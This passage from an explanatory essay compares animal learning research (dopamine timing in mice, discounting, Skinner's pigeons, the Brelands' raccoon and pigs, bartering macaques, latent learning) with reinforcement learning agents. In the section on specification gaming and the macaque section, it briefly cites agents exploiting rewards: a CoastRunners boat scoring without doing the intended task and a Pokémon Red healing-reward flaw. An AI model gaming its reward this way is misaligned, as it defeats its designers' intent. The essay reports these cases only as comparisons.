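so the gap cancels out. The rule failed at one-hour gaps, where it predicted learning after 1.3 rewards.

Dopamine followed the same pattern. The mice developed a dopamine response to the tone after about 36 rewards with one-minute gaps and about 3.6 with 10-minute gaps. In both cases, this response appeared before their behaviour changed.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with 10-minute gaps between rewards received only six a day, which might have made each reward more exciting or given the mice more nights to absorb what they had learned. But mice that received six rewards a day at one-minute gaps learned slowly, even when they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. Adding unrelated tones to the 10-minute gaps did not slow learning. Adding chocolate milk slowed it only a little (learning then took 12 rewards), so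 the time between rewards of the same kind seems to matter most.

In another test, the tones still came a minute apart, but the mice got sugar after only half of them. They learned after 45 rewards, or about 90 tones. Mice that always got sugar needed 94 tones, so removing half the rewards did not delay learning. But two of the ten mice never began licking at the tone, and the others ended up licking less than half as often as the mice that were always rewarded.

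### Looking back from a reward

In an ordinary prediction-error model, the learner looks forward from the tone and asks what will follow. Burke and colleagues favour a model called ANCCR, which some of them had developed earlier. In ANCCR, the learner looks back whenever a reward arrives and updates its estimate of how often the tone came before it. It then converts this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

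$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{tone}) = P(\text{tone} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{tone})}$$

Suppose that in the past hour a mouse heard 12 tones and got sugar six times, always after a tone. The probability looking back from a reward to a tone, $P(\text{tone} \mid \text{reward})$, is therefore 1. Sugar was half as common as tones, so the forecast is a 50% chance of sugar after the next tone.

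The conversion makes sense only if the overall frequencies and the backward estimate cover the same stretch of the past. The learner updates the frequencies continuously, but can update the backward estimate only when it gets a reward. For that estimate to reflect the last hour, each reward should count for about a sixtieth of it when there are 60 rewards in an hour, and about a sixth when there are six. The amount learned from each reward therefore grows with the time between rewards, as it did in the mice.

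The researchers fitted ANCCR and two older models to their data. Both older models, one of which was based on prediction errors, needed more training time as the gaps grew. When the researchers gave the prediction-error model a learning rate that rose with the gap, it fit the data much better. By their measure, the data still favoured ANCCR by about 16 to 1, compared with more than 500,000 to 1 against the unmodified models. They reasonably object that nothing in the prediction-error theory explains why the learning rate should rise with the gap, though this objection concerns the theory's elegance more than its fit to the data.

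The timing of dopamine's response to missing rewards is better evidence for ANCCR. In the mice that got sugar half the time, dopamine began to rise at the tone after about 25 unrewarded tones, but it did not begin to dip when the sugar failed to come until after about 107. In the standard prediction-error model, the two responses should develop together, because dopamine should dip when a mouse expects sugar and gets none. Burke and colleagues accept that a version of this model in which mice learn the timing of the reward later might explain the delay.

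Gallistel's theory could also explain the main result. All the mice waited equally long between tone and sugar, so making the gap ten times longer also made the tone about ten times more informative. *A matter of time* describes experiments by Harris and Gallistel in which the ratio of gap to wait explained how quickly rats learned that a light predicts food. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024), animals learned at similar speeds when the researchers made both the tones and the gaps four times longer, which also suggests that relative time matters.

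The two theories make different predictions when some tones go unrewarded. Skipping half the rewards doubles both the time spent hearing tones and the time spent waiting for each reward. The ratio between these times stays the same, so the theory based on that ratio predicts that the mice will need as many rewards as before. They needed half as many, which is evidence against the usual form of that theory, though a form that calculates information backwards from each reward might still fit the results. Burke and colleagues did not vary the delay between tone and sugar in these experiments, so their results do not show that this delay is unimportant.

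Alternatively, mice may replay each experience during the gap and so get extra practice. The unrelated tones should have crowded out some of this replay, but they did not impair learning. Replay could still explain the results if the brain mainly replays rewarded experiences, but it would then be very similar to looking back from a reward.

Frequent rewards may still help agents in games, which first have to find the right actions. The mice only had to learn that one signal predicts one reward, and the reward came whatever they did. Burke and colleagues also suspect that skills need repetition for other reasons, such as learning to make fine movements. The results more strongly suggest that animals, unlike simple learning algorithms, do not learn a fixed amount from each reward.

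### Why animals change their minds

An agent's discount factor makes the value of a reward fall exponentially with delay. As Masset (2025) explains, this form follows from the learning rule, which at every step adds the reward to a discounted copy of the next estimate. Animals' choices usually fit a *hyperbolic* curve better:

$$\text{exponential: } \gamma^t \qquad\qquad \text{hyperbolic: } \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

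Here $t$ is the delay and $k$ sets how impatient the animal is. The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so an animal can change its preference as a reward gets closer.

Suppose an animal can choose between 5 pellets and 10 pellets that come 10 seconds later. The table compares hyperbolic discounting with $k = 0.2$ to exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9 per second.

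| Choice | Hyperbolic value | Exponential value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pellets now | **5.0** | **5.0** |
| 10 pellets in 10 seconds | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 pellets in 30 seconds | 0.71 | **0.21** |
| 10 pellets in 40 seconds | **1.11** | 0.15 |

Thirty seconds before the smaller reward becomes available, the hyperbolic chooser prefers the larger one, but it switches to the smaller reward once that is available. The exponential chooser prefers the smaller reward both times, because the extra 30 seconds of delay reduce both values by the same proportion.

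Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, give an example of how people's preferences can reverse when both rewards are moved further into the future. Most people would take $100 now over $105 in a month, but would choose $105 in 13 months over $100 in a year. Experiments have found similar reversals in pigeons and rats.

The hyperbolic curve describes these choices without explaining them. One proposed explanation is that animals try to get as much food as possible per unit of time. If an animal must wait for a time $I$ after each reward $r$ before it can choose again, the rate of food is

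$$\frac{r}{I+t} = \frac{r}{I} \times \frac{1}{1+t/I}$$

which has the hyperbolic form with $k = 1/I$. But the explanation fails when every choice takes the same total time, as in Cheung and Cardinal's test. The larger reward then always gives more food per minute, and in many such experiments animals still sometimes take the smaller one. Namboodiri and colleagues describe another proposal, in which animals ignore the wait after a reward. It fits some foraging experiments better but implies much steeper discounting than researchers have measured.

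An agent could also reverse its preferences if it combined several discount factors. In the pellet example, averaging the values from discount factors of 0.7 and 0.98 makes the agent prefer 5 pellets now to 10 later, but prefer the 10 when both rewards are delayed by another 30 seconds. The preference reverses because the values from the 0.7 discount factor affect the choice at short delays but are close to zero at long ones.

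### Late information counts for less

People can also neglect delayed consequences without being impatient. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026), people repeatedly chose between coloured rectangles or patterned discs that were worth different numbers of points. They saw some of the points immediately and the rest after their next choice. An option worth 12 points on average might show 8 and then 4, or 4 and then 8, with a small random amount added. Both parts counted equally, and everyone received their earnings at the end of the study, so people had no reason to prefer early points.

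Participants nevertheless gave the immediate part 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed part in the colour experiment and 1.4 times as much in the pattern experiment. With colours, they chose correctly 88% of the time when the better option showed its larger part first and the worse one showed its larger part second, but only 53% of the time when the order was reversed. The bias grew with practice. It also appeared when people learned by watching someone else choose, so it does not depend on the learner having just made the choice.

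The researchers suggest that people learn more slowly from delayed feedback. A model with separate learning rates fit only 48% of the participants better than a model with one rate, so this explanation probably does not apply to everyone. Even so, some people may seem impatient because they have not learned what the later rewards are.

Delay can also affect how people learn physical skills. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes an experiment in which people who received their reward after 1 second kept improving, while those who waited 6 seconds learned quickly at first but levelled off at a lower standard. It also cites evidence that people judge causes better across a delay when they have cues about how the events are arranged in time. A game-playing agent that starts from random actions has no initial knowledge of how events are arranged in time.

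### Pigeons that danced for free food

If animals credit whatever they did shortly before a reward, they should sometimes credit an action that didn't cause it. Skinner tested this in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) by giving hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a habit clear enough for two observers to count. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, another pushed its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

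Skinner's explanation was that a bird repeats whatever it happened to be doing when food appeared. This makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food appears, which strengthens the habit (summarized in Timberlake and Lucas, 1985). Food once a minute worked much less well, as the explanation predicts, because a bird does many other things in a minute. But once a habit was strong, it could last. One bird that hopped from side to side made over 10,000 more hops after the food stopped.

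Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did during each second between meals. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. The researchers also tested pigeons that had to peck a key to get food.

The birds' behaviour fell into two groups. Soon after eating, they turned, flapped, pecked the floor or walked along the wall, and these *interim activities* varied from bird to bird. As the next meal approached, they switched to a *terminal response* that continued until the food came. When food came every 12 seconds, the terminal response in all four birds was pecking at the wall near the food opening, which began 6 to 8 seconds after the last meal. The overall pattern was almost the same when the birds had to peck for their food.

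Accidental reward alone does not easily explain this. The birds did the same thing just before food arrived, but they should have ended up doing different things if chance had decided which action the food reinforced. Their interim activities differed, but these rarely happened close to the time food arrived. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that an animal's existing tendencies produce behaviours suited to the situation, and that reward then selects among them. Pigeons tend to peck when they expect food, and this tendency can override what a trainer rewards.

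The experiments are not exactly comparable. Staddon and Simmelhag studied birds after dozens of daily sessions, but Skinner did not report how long most of his birds had trained, so he may have seen earlier habits that pecking would later have replaced. Steele (2019) notes that many other details of Skinner's method are also missing. One of Skinner's birds picked up a different habit after its food stopped and later resumed, which suggests that chance also had some influence.

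The regular timing of the food taught the pigeons when to expect it but did not determine what they did while they waited. Something similar would happen to an agent that received a reward every 15 seconds regardless of its actions. At first, the agent would not predict the rewards, and the algorithm would reinforce whatever it had just done. Once the value function could predict each reward from the time since the last one, the prediction errors would shrink to almost nothing. Training would then do little to strengthen or remove the agent's accidental habits.

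## When animals do not do what the trainer rewarded

Pecking while waiting for free food did the pigeons no harm, because the food came anyway. Habits like this can keep an animal from getting food when it has to do something else to earn it. The animal may gradually stop doing the right action even though the trainer rewards that action promptly.

### A raccoon that held on to its coins

Keller and Marian Breland studied under Skinner and then started a business training animals for zoos, shops and television. By 1961 they had trained over 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

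The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for a piggy-bank display. It easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds. When the Brelands required two coins for each piece of food, the raccoon rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes. The rubbing earned no food, yet it got worse over time, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

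Pigs trained to carry large wooden coins to a bank had a similar problem. They usually had to deposit four or five coins for each reward. They worked quickly at first, but after some weeks or months they began dropping the coins, pushing them along with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig took about 10 minutes to move four coins 6 feet and didn't earn enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

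Some chickens had to peck toy capsules off a slide. About 20% of them dragged capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor instead. Other chickens learned to swing a toy baseball bat from inside a cage. When the trainers removed the cage, the chickens chased the ball all over the field. They had never been able to reach the ball before, so food can't have accidentally reinforced chasing it.

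The Brelands found a use for one of these habits. They had wanted chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half began scratching at it. They turned this into a "dancing chicken" exhibit, in which a bird might make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour day. Scratching did not delay the food, so accidental reward might explain it, as with the habits Skinner described. Accidental reward is a much poorer explanation for the behavior of the raccoon and the pigs, which delayed their food.

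### Treating a coin as food

The Brelands called the problem *instinctive drift*. The animals drifted towards the ways their species normally handles food. Raccoons rub and wash their food, pigs root in the ground, and chickens scratch for food and break open seed pods.

*It Takes More Than Fish* (Kuczaj and Xitco, 2002) explains that a coin that regularly leads to food becomes a substitute for food, so the raccoon handles it like food. This would explain why the problem grew with training. The paper also describes rats that had to put a metal ball in a slot to get food. The rats pawed and gnawed the ball instead, and the longer they had gone without eating, the more they did this. In another experiment, a ball rolled across the floor before food arrived. The rats handled it whether they had to catch it or only had to see it roll past.

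These experiments are important because the Brelands mostly gave examples, with few counts and no comparison groups. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes a still clearer experiment with pigeons. A key lit up before food arrived, but pecking the lit key cancelled the food. The pigeons pecked less than they otherwise would have, but they kept pecking and so lost food.

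An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would learn to wait, because waiting earns food and pecking earns none. Dayan and colleagues modelled the pigeons by adding an innate pull towards pecking, which grows with the amount of food the bird expects:

$$P(\text{wait}) = \sigma\big(\mu\,[(1-\omega)(q_{\text{wait}} - q_{\text{peck}}) - \omega v]\big)$$

Here $q_{\text{wait}}$ and $q_{\text{peck}}$ are the learned values of the two actions, and $v$ is the average reward the bird expects on each trial. The parameter $\omega$ is the weight of the innate pull, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the bird favours the better option. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

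Suppose food is worth 1 and the bird has learned the correct values, 1 for waiting and 0 for pecking. With $\mu$ at 5 and no innate pull, it waits on 99% of trials. With $\omega$ at 0.2 it waits on about 95%, and with $\omega$ at 0.8 it waits on only 38%. More practice doesn't help, because the bird already knows which action is better. If it waited more often, it would get more food and expect more, which would strengthen the pull towards pecking.

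Dayan and colleagues chose these weights to illustrate the idea, not to match measurements from real pigeons. The model shows that an innate response could produce this behaviour, but other explanations remain possible.

In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland recalls that researchers interested in species differences reacted very positively to the Brelands' conclusions. Some behaviour analysts, at first including Skinner, thought the couple were abandoning the field.

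### Why this is not specification gaming

The CoastRunners boat earned a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, whereas the raccoon got less food when it didn't do what its trainers wanted. Someone who watched only the reward would therefore notice the raccoon's problem but miss the boat's.

The maze agents that collected useless keys are more similar to the raccoon, because they too valued an object that had previously led to a reward. But they encountered the surplus keys only after their training had ended. More training in the new mazes would probably have corrected them, whereas the raccoon got worse as its training continued.

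The closest parallel in agents is perhaps VPT's penalty for departing from human play, which also favoured old habits over reward. But the penalty weakened during training and did not get stronger when the agent expected more reward.

### Monkeys that steal in order to trade

Some animals do gain by exploiting a rule. Kuczaj and Xitco mention experiments from the 1930s in which chimpanzees worked for tokens they could exchange for food. Chimpanzees that lived together also begged for tokens and stole them. A stolen token presumably bought as much food as an earned one, but the review does not report how often chimpanzees stole them.

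Much better evidence comes from the Uluwatu Temple in Bali, where long-tailed macaques steal visitors' belongings and return them for food. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, filmed the monkeys on 273 days and analysed over 5,000 attempted thefts. Nobody set out to train the monkeys, but whoever trades food for a stolen object, usually temple staff, rewards the theft.

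Staff seldom offered food for some objects and nearly always did for others:

| Stolen object | Thefts after which people tried to trade |
|---|---|
| Empty containers | 8% |
| Accessories, such as hairpins | 16% |
| Hats | 74% |
| Shoes | 76% |
| Glasses | 91% |
| Electronic devices and wallets | 99% |

Older monkeys seemed to know which objects were more valuable. The researchers offered 15 monkeys a choice between a hat or shoe and something more valuable, either glasses or a phone. Adults took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 choices and young adults in 68 of 80, but juveniles in only 45 of 80. Both older groups also waited for more food before returning a valuable object, and were less likely to accept their least favourite food.

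This is strong evidence that the monkeys benefit from the rule, but weaker evidence about how they learn to do so. The researchers compared monkeys of different ages instead of following the same ones as they grew up, and older monkeys are also stronger, which helps when pulling a sandal off someone's foot. The choice test included only five monkeys per age group. Contrary to one prediction, monkeys with a valuable object did not refuse significantly more food before accepting a different kind.

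Leca and colleagues describe robbing and bartering as specific to Uluwatu, but *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering” among subadult male long-tailed macaques* cites reports of it from other populations in Bali. The paper also cites reports of other macaque species stealing objects and sometimes exchanging them for food.

The temple's rule has the same flaw as the healing reward in Pokémon Red. Both reward the learner for restoring something but don't penalise the earlier loss. A programmer could subtract points for each theft, but the temple staff can't take back food a monkey has already eaten.

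### Learning a maze without food

Animals also learn things that nobody rewards. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats through a maze once a day and counted their wrong turns. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found food only from day 11. The rats without food improved slightly.

The third group's errors then fell sharply. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that these rats did as well on day 12 as those that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use that knowledge until they found food. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

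A single reward could not have had this effect through one-step learning, because the first meal would have improved only the last turn before it. Eligibility traces could have credited earlier turns too, but the rat would still have needed to tell the right turns from the wrong ones on the same run.

An agent with a world model, such as DreamerV3, can also learn a layout before it finds a reward. PPO in its usual form has no world model, so it would learn almost nothing about the route in ten days without food.

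The experiment does not show that the rats learned without any reward at all. Exploring may be rewarding in itself, and so may leaving the maze at the end of a run. It does show that food was not necessary for learning the layout. (Histories often present Tolman's later work on "cognitive maps" as a break with behaviourism, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman was continuing a debate among behaviourists.)

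Dolphins can also use what they know to find a better method than the one people showed them. *Can Dolphins Plan their Behavior?* (Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory, 2010) describes a test in which two dolphins had to drop four weights into a device to release a fish. They had learned the task by watching divers, who always carried one weight at a time. When the researchers put the weights further away, both dolphins soon began carrying several at once.

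The dolphins would have earned the same fish by carrying one weight at a time, so they changed their method to save effort, unlike the pigs, which made their task longer. This suggests planning, though a test of only two animals is weak evidence about dolphins in general. In a second test, the dolphins had one weight for three boxes, each containing a fish. One box kept the weight, and both dolphins quickly learned to use that box last. Trial and error could explain this result more easily, because a dolphin that used that box first immediately lost the chance to get the other fish.

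### Animals and agents compared

| | Animal with a trainer | Agent in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reward | Evolution shaped what the animal finds rewarding, and the trainer decides when to provide it | A programmer writes the reward or trains a model to calculate it |
| Rewards needed | Sometimes only a few for a simple association | Often many thousands for a long task learned from scratch |
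| What the learner starts with | Instincts and earlier experience | Random behaviour, or habits and knowledge from human data |
| What death does | Ends the animal's learning | Ends the run, but training continues |
| Whether people can inspect the reward | Only partly, through behaviour and brain recordings | Usually, by reading the code and recording every reward |

The number of rewards needed differs partly because the tasks differ. Burke and colleagues' mice sometimes needed only a few rewards, but they didn't have to find a long sequence of actions. The Crafter study is a fairer comparison because people and agents played nearly the same game. The agents still needed far more steps than people, though people started with much more knowledge.

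Animals can also keep working when food is very rare. Kuczaj and Xitco describe chimpanzees that pressed a key 125 times for each token and needed 50 tokens for food, a total of 6,250 presses. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 per press, the food would be worth about 0.2% of its full value at the first press. The tokens acted as rewards along the way, but their value depended on the food the chimpanzees could exchange them for.

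Instincts can speed up learning as well as interfere with it. Dayan and colleagues report that pigeons start pecking a lit key sooner when food follows the light whatever they do than when they have to peck to get it. The Brelands concluded that trainers cannot treat an animal as a blank slate or assume it will learn every action equally easily. An agent with random initial weights is closer to a blank slate, but its controls still make some actions much easier to discover than others.

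Trial and error is far more dangerous for animals than for game agents, because an animal cannot learn from a mistake that kills it. The Gemini agents in Minecraft died hundreds of times and still won. Evolution can favour other animals that avoid the fatal mistake, and Kuczaj and colleagues point out that planning lets an animal reject a dangerous action without trying it.

Even experienced trainers may be wrong about what they are rewarding. Marine mammals usually get their full daily food whether or not they perform well. Kuczaj and Xitco suggest that fish may therefore work partly as a signal of success. They describe a young killer whale whose trainers rewarded it for six months with touch, toys and their own company instead of food. It learned as quickly as other whales. This is only one animal, but it shows that food rewards are not always necessary.

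A programmer can at least check which events earned points, though learned rewards such as Motif's are harder to understand. Reading the reward code does not show what goal the agent has learned.

### Do instincts work through reward?

Byrnes treats innate drives as the brain's reward function, the rule that determines what counts as rewarding. In this account, the drives make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and some of them are social. People then learn their desires from these rewards.

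According to *Reward Function Design*, genes can specify some rewards much more easily than others. They can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not one for every reason to think a spider is nearby. If only seeing the spider felt bad, a person could learn to avoid the feeling by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain's innate reward system also responds to thoughts that resemble the original trigger, so thinking about a hidden spider can feel bad and imagining a friend's admiration can feel good.

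Most programmed rewards depend only on an agent's visible actions or the state of its surroundings. Byrnes thinks rewards based partly on an agent's thoughts, as human social drives are, might help make future AI less ruthless.

The misbehaving animals suggest the objection that evolution may influence behaviour directly as well as through rewards. In Dayan and colleagues' model, which was not a response to Byrnes, the pigeon pecks even though it has correctly learned that waiting brings more reward. If real brains work this way, someone who knew an animal's entire reward function could still fail to predict its behaviour.

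Byrnes could reply that pecking a lit key or rubbing a coin is itself rewarding. The raccoon would then be collecting two rewards, and its trainers would control only one of them. Activities can act as rewards. Kuczaj and Xitco describe rats that licked a drinking tube when they weren't thirsty, because licking it unlocked a running wheel.

Researchers could test whether raccoons find rubbing coins rewarding by letting a raccoon pull a lever for a coin it can rub, or for one it can see but not touch, with both coins predicting food equally well. If the raccoon worked harder for the coin it could rub, rubbing would probably be rewarding. If it worked equally hard for both but still rubbed the coin whenever it could, the rubbing would more likely be a direct instinctive response.
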